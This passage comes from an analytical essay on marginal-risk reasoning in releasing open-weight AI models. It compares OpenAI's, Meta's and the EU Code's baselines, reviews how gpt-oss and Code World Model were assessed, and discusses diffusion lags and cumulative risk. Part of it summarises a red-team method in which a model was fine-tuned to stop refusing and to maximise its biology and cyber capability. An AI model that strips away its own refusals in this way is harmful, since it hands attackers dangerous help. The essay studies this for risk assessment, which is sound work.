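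No diffusion model appears to have passed such a test on predictions made in advance. The closest example is from 2024, when Epoch AI expected the gap between open-weight and closed AI models to close rapidly. Özcan and colleagues describe the evidence by July 2025 as mixed, because DeepSeek had closed the gap but Meta's Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations. "Rapidly" is too vague for either result to confirm or refute the prediction. Anthropic likewise expected Mythos Preview's abilities to spread "eventually", without giving a date.

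AISI's range of 4 to 7 months would have been accurate in this case. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gives August to November, and GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September. But this is only one case, and AISI had not made the prediction. It had said that its results could not show whether open-weight AI models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

AISI's Zero Energy network could provide a clearer test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, can break through it. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight AI model should do the same between January and April 2027. For a developer with a tenth of OpenAI's budget and a threefold yearly gain, the catch-up formula gives late 2028. These dates are far enough apart for a single result to count strongly against one of them, provided AISI keeps the network secret and its difficulty unchanged.

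## Excluding a hazard because the capability is already available

A developer who expects a dangerous capability to spread within months may see little point in holding back its own AI model. It may reason that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, or soon will be able to, so one more model adds little risk and needs less testing or protection. This argument from marginal risk can be correct. For example, an attacker gains nothing from a new model that is no better in any way than one they have already downloaded.

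Whether a hazard can be excluded because the capability is already available depends on the baseline. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing an attack with the tools of 2021, a 20% chance with the AI models now public, and a 21% chance with a new one. The new model adds only one percentage point to the chance with today's public models, but it makes the novice more than four times as likely to succeed as with the tools of 2021.

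The baseline also differs between attackers. CSIS describes each one as starting with some of the necessary money, skill and equipment. If the AI models already public are useful only to experts, a new model that is easier to use could help novices a great deal without helping experts at all.

A developer can test public AI models to find out whether they already have a capability, but a claim that they soon will depends on an unverified model of how capabilities spread.

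### Where the argument appears in the rules

OpenAI's "net new" criterion for choosing hazard categories resembles a marginal-risk test but uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a category stays net new however many dangerous AI models other companies release. OpenAI's High threshold for biology also measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's, which had no fixed baseline date. Under the framework Meta adopted in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), a harm was net new if nobody could cause it with "existing tools and resources". That baseline rises whenever someone publishes a more capable AI model.

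OpenAI does let the baseline move when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases an AI model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that category. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
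- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stricter than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Meta's 2025 framework made the marginal argument part of its highest threshold. Meta would stop developing an AI model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios if Meta could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this threshold would let two companies with equally dangerous AI models each say that theirs was not unique. A lower threshold partly addressed this problem, since Meta would not release an AI model that gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario, unique or not. But the framework did not specify which tools to measure uplift against.

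Meta has since dropped the word "uniquely". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April. Under the new framework, Meta assesses whether an AI model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which two equally capable models can both do. Meta still uses a reference class of similar AI models, including other companies', to anticipate risks and decide which assessments to run.

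The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) contains the most direct version of the argument. Signatories normally have to protect their AI models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The exemption covers only these security duties, so the signatory still has to assess the model's risks.

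The reasoning is mostly sound, since few thieves would steal an AI model worse than one they can get for free. The rule requires no forecast, because it counts only AI models that are already public. However, it doesn't specify whether an AI model that is weaker in general but stronger in biology counts as "inferior". The Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" AI models avoids this problem by comparing them one risk at a time, and the exemption should do the same.

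The exemption also accounts only for theft. An intruder might instead secretly alter an AI model that millions of people use, and a better public model would not protect those users. In addition, a model in training may start out worse than the public ones and overtake them before it is finished. The company needs its security in place by the time that happens.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

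OpenAI used a marginal-risk comparison when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight AI models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

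The researchers first trained the AI model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols that another AI model had inserted errors into. For cyber-attacks, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology results show why testers cannot rely on the released version of an open-weight AI model. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%, but it fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

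Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with two baselines. One was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High threshold. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and did worse on the company's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no AI model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them.

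The other baseline was the open-weight AI models then available. On the SecureBio tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Without a browser, the released gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open-weight model on most of the biology tests. The exception was a new test of practical troubleshooting, based on unpublished protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories. Both versions of gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than the other models. Since those models could not have learned the answers online, this comparison is perhaps the most informative, and it shows an increase in capability most clearly.

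OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get them to do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss. If so, the true increase was smaller than the measured one. They conclude that the release may add a small amount of biological capability but does not substantially advance the frontier.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that even the fine-tuned version did not reach the High capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's case for release therefore rested on the model's absolute level of ability as well as its marginal risk compared with the alternatives.

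Outsiders could check only part of the absolute claim. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on protocol errors, mattered a great deal. It asked how OpenAI decides that an AI model is High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

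The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR to judge the merits of publishing the weights. METR also did not examine what would happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result. Such retraining is one way an open-weight release can later lead to more harm than the tests at launch suggest.

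*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses results from the same release to argue for more caution. It reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 points of OpenAI's best closed AI model on the test of hands-on biological knowledge, and that other open-weight AI models performed comparably. The best AI models were within five points of human experts. So gpt-oss added little on this test because public AI models were already close to expert level. That is reassuring about the release, but it doesn't show that the hazard is low.

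### How Meta assessed Code World Model

Meta relied more heavily on comparison with other AI models when it assessed Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM with three other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
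|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on hazardous cyber knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Professional hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Private software-exploitation tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Virology troubleshooting (experts: 22%) | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens (experts: 31%) | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
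| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Meta concluded that CWM performed at or below the level of the other AI models and added no frontier risk to what was already available. CWM did not beat the best rival on any of the six tests in the table, though it beat at least one rival on three of them. Comparing it with the best rival is reasonable when an attacker could download all three rivals. But some of the tests were too small to reveal much, and 12 exploitation tasks could easily miss a real difference.

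Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not fine-tune its model, CWM, to be more harmful. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future assessments. It tested all four models without such fine-tuning, so the comparison was fairly even, but it couldn't show whether CWM would improve more than the others if fine-tuned. CWM is also far smaller than Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, so people can run it on less hardware. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning and ease of use among the differences that test scores do not capture.

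Meta rated CWM's risk "moderate", the level at which its 2025 framework permitted release. The framework reserved that rating for AI models that would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Comparing CWM with the three public AI models supports the rating only if those models do not provide significant uplift either, or if Meta counts only uplift beyond what they already provide. On the virology and pathogen tests, all four AI models scored about as well as human experts or better. These scores don't show that any of the models could help a novice carry out an attack, but they make CWM's similarity to the other three weak evidence of safety.

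### When the estimated lag is wrong

Both assessments compared a new AI model with ones already public. If the equivalents are not public yet, the developer has to estimate when they will be. In the simplest case,

harm added by a release = harm per month × months until others catch up.

Once attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the release no longer makes a difference. If it causes $10 million of harm a month until then, the total is $40 million for a lag of 4 months and $120 million for a lag of 12 months. A developer who assumes 4 months when the true lag is 12 therefore counts only a third of the harm.

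The error can be larger if attackers take time to learn how to use the AI model. If monthly harm starts at zero and grows by the same amount each month, total harm rises with the square of the lag, so a lag of 12 months instead of 4 means nine times as much harm.

Assuming that capabilities spread more slowly than they do causes different mistakes. A regulator that expects a capability to stay with the leading companies for two years may not test other developers' AI models for it. Defenders may also overestimate how long they have to prepare. Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace vulnerable software and expects attackers to gain a new hacking ability in twelve. If attackers gain it in four months, the group will be exposed for five months.

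Which estimate of the lag is cautious depends on who is using it. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model should worry that the lag is long, because the release would then give attackers an ability they would otherwise have waited longer to get. For a hospital preparing its defences, the concern is a short lag. If both use the same middle estimate, at least one of them is probably taking more risk than it realises.

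The developer also has to decide when a capability counts as already available. A closed AI model that blocks dangerous requests is not equivalent to a model with published weights and the same underlying ability. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might achieve by getting round the public version's safeguards, which they described as an upper bound. If those safeguards worked well, attackers had much less help available than the comparison suggests.

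### How small increases add up

Even a developer who measures the alternatives perfectly can contribute to a large increase in risk. Suppose ten open-weight AI models appear one after another, and each raises the risk by 10% compared with the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but together the ten models multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

A limit on each step would not prevent this. If a regulator allowed increases of up to 15% over the latest public AI model, all ten releases would pass. If it measured from the starting point instead, the second release, at 21%, would already exceed the limit.

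If one company's AI models drift in this way, the company can correct the problem by going back to its last full assessment. In this case, the ten models may come from ten different companies. Each has caused at most a small part of the increase, and none can recall the weights it has published.

Even when progress is fast, a developer that compares its AI model with one released three weeks earlier might report only a small increase every time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber-attack tasks that the best AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by 10% about every three weeks. Task length is not the same as risk, but it shows how quickly a recent baseline moves.

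The releases of gpt-oss and CWM form a short chain of this kind. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with earlier open-weight AI models, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for CWM. Of the four models, gpt-oss scored highest on most of the biology tests. Including it made little difference for CWM, which would otherwise have led on the test of laboratory protocols, but by less than the margin of error. A stronger AI model than CWM, however, could have passed only because gpt-oss was in the baseline.

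Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open-weight AI models to High or Critical without any one clear jump. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones does not solve this problem, because closed models improve too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive evaluation for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier. As with Microsoft's 2025 definition, a model that only equalled the best closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra, would not qualify for that evaluation.

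### When the prediction helps to cause the spread

If a developer publishes an AI model because it expects others to catch up soon, the release lets them catch up immediately. Suppose two companies would each prefer to keep a dangerous capability private, but each expects the other to publish it within four months. Both conclude that waiting would achieve little, so both publish. Each can then cite the other's release as proof that its forecast was right, even though neither would have published if it had expected the other to wait.

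A diffusion model is harder to verify when developers act on its forecasts. A short lag between a capability's first appearance and its wider release may mean that the capability was easy to reproduce, or that developers released it because the model predicted it would soon be available anyway. A researcher who counts releases prompted by the forecast as independent evidence of fast diffusion will predict an even shorter lag next time, which gives the next developer a stronger reason to publish.

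OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards limit this effect. It has to wait until another developer has released a dangerous AI model, so a forecast isn't enough. If two companies both followed the rule, neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's, since each would have to remain stricter. But a careless developer that didn't follow the rule could keep lowering the standard, and OpenAI could relax its own safeguards each time while staying stricter than that developer. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if OpenAI measures the increase from a fixed starting point and not from the careless developer's latest release.

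### The case for a moving baseline

Supporters of measuring marginal risk can reply that a fixed baseline leaves out the alternatives attackers now have. In the example at the start of this section, the new AI model was part of a 16-point rise since 2021, but blocking it would lower the novice's chance of success by only one point, because the novice would use the AI models that are already public. Heavy safeguards would burden legitimate users and prevent almost no harm, and a smaller developer might be unable to afford them.

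*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers the added risk minimal if an open-weight AI model only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, becomes less useful for telling AI models apart over time. Once even weak models give a novice much more help than those tools did, nearly every new model will cross the threshold.

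This defence is convincing about safeguards, whose value depends on what attackers would do without the AI model. It's much less convincing as a reason to skip tests, because a developer cannot know that its AI model adds little until someone has measured both the model and the alternatives. OpenAI and Meta both ran tests before making this argument.

A test can also be useful when it doesn't change the release decision. If it shows that public AI models already give dangerous help, governments and defenders need to know, even if holding back one more would achieve nothing.

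### Making the comparison more reliable

Developers could report two figures, one measured from a fixed date and the other from the best tools now public. The first shows how much the hazard has grown since that date, and the second shows how much this release would add. A regulator could set a limit on the total increase since the fixed date, so that a series of small steps eventually triggers a full assessment. The regulator would occasionally have to choose a new date, but it could do so openly and explain why the risk accumulated up to then was acceptable.

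The comparison also needs better evidence about the alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare AI models with them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight AI models add compared with closed ones. Testers should give the alternatives the same fine-tuning and tools as the new AI model. OpenAI said it did not have the capacity to do this for every rival, but a government institute could do it once and share the results with all developers.

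CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without an AI model. For novices, a laboratory trial comparing the new model with both older tools and existing AI would need three groups: one with older tools, one with the best public AI models, and one with those plus the new model. Hong and colleagues' experiment needed roughly 320 people per group to detect a doubling, so this trial would need about 960. It would often need more, because the difference between the last two groups would be much smaller than a doubling.

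These comparisons go out of date like any other exclusion, and the framework for open-weight AI models advises developers to test again after a material change in the model's training, tools or release method.

If the argument depends on the capability spreading in the future, a developer can check whether its decision stays the same across the plausible range of lags. The table continues the example of $10 million in harm a month, on the assumption that safeguards would prevent half of it.

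| Lag | Harm added by the release | Harm averted by safeguards | Safeguards costing $10 million | Safeguards costing $40 million | Safeguards costing $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $40 million | $20 million | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 7 months | $70 million | $35 million | Worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 12 months | $120 million | $60 million | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
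| 24 months | $240 million | $120 million | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |

The developer should adopt the $10 million safeguards at any lag in this range, so it doesn't need an accurate diffusion model for that decision. The $150 million safeguards are never worth their cost in this range, although the developer must still ask whether the benefits of releasing the AI model justify the harm. Only the decision about the $40 million safeguards depends on the forecast, and it changes at a lag of eight months.

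In that case, the developer could offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Samwald and colleagues include such staged access among their examples of safeguards. The developer can wait until tests show that an equally capable open-weight model exists, so it doesn't have to predict when one will appear. Researchers who need the weights would also have to wait. If every developer followed this policy, none would be the first to publish a dangerous capability, but if one developer made an exception, the others could then publish too.
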